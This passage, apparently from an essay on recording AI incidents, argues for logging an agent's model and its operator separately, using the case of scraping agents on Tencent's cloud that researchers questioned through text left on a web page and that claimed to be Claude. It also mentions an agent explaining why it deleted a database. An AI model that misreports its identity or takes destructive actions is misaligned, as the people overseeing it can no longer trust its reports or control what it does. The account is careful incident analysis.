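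Keeping "model" and "operator" as separate entries is useful because one can change without the other. In October a volunteer group called the Swarmchasers reported that agents running on the cloud service of the Chinese company Tencent were collecting data from a rival's maps. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* describes the group's preliminary view that the agents were probably Tencent's own models. Part of the evidence was the name of a server the traffic had passed through, which the group treated as self-reported because whoever runs such a server can call it anything.

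The group then questioned the agents by leaving questions on a web page that the agents seemed to be reading. Some replied that they were Claude. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, the researchers analysed the writing and thought this unlikely. They thought it more plausible that the agents had instructions of the kind used in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. A more remote possibility was that someone had trained the agents on text written by Claude. Unnamed sources close to Tencent said that the agents ran on other companies' models.

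These agents had probably named the wrong model, although the wiki agents had named their operator correctly. An agent's statement about its identity therefore belongs in the record as an output, like its explanation of why it deleted a database. The evidence that Tencent was the operator still consists of internet addresses, the server's name and anonymous sources, and Tencent has not officially responded. A careful entry would now read "operator: probably Tencent; model: unknown, self-reported as Claude".
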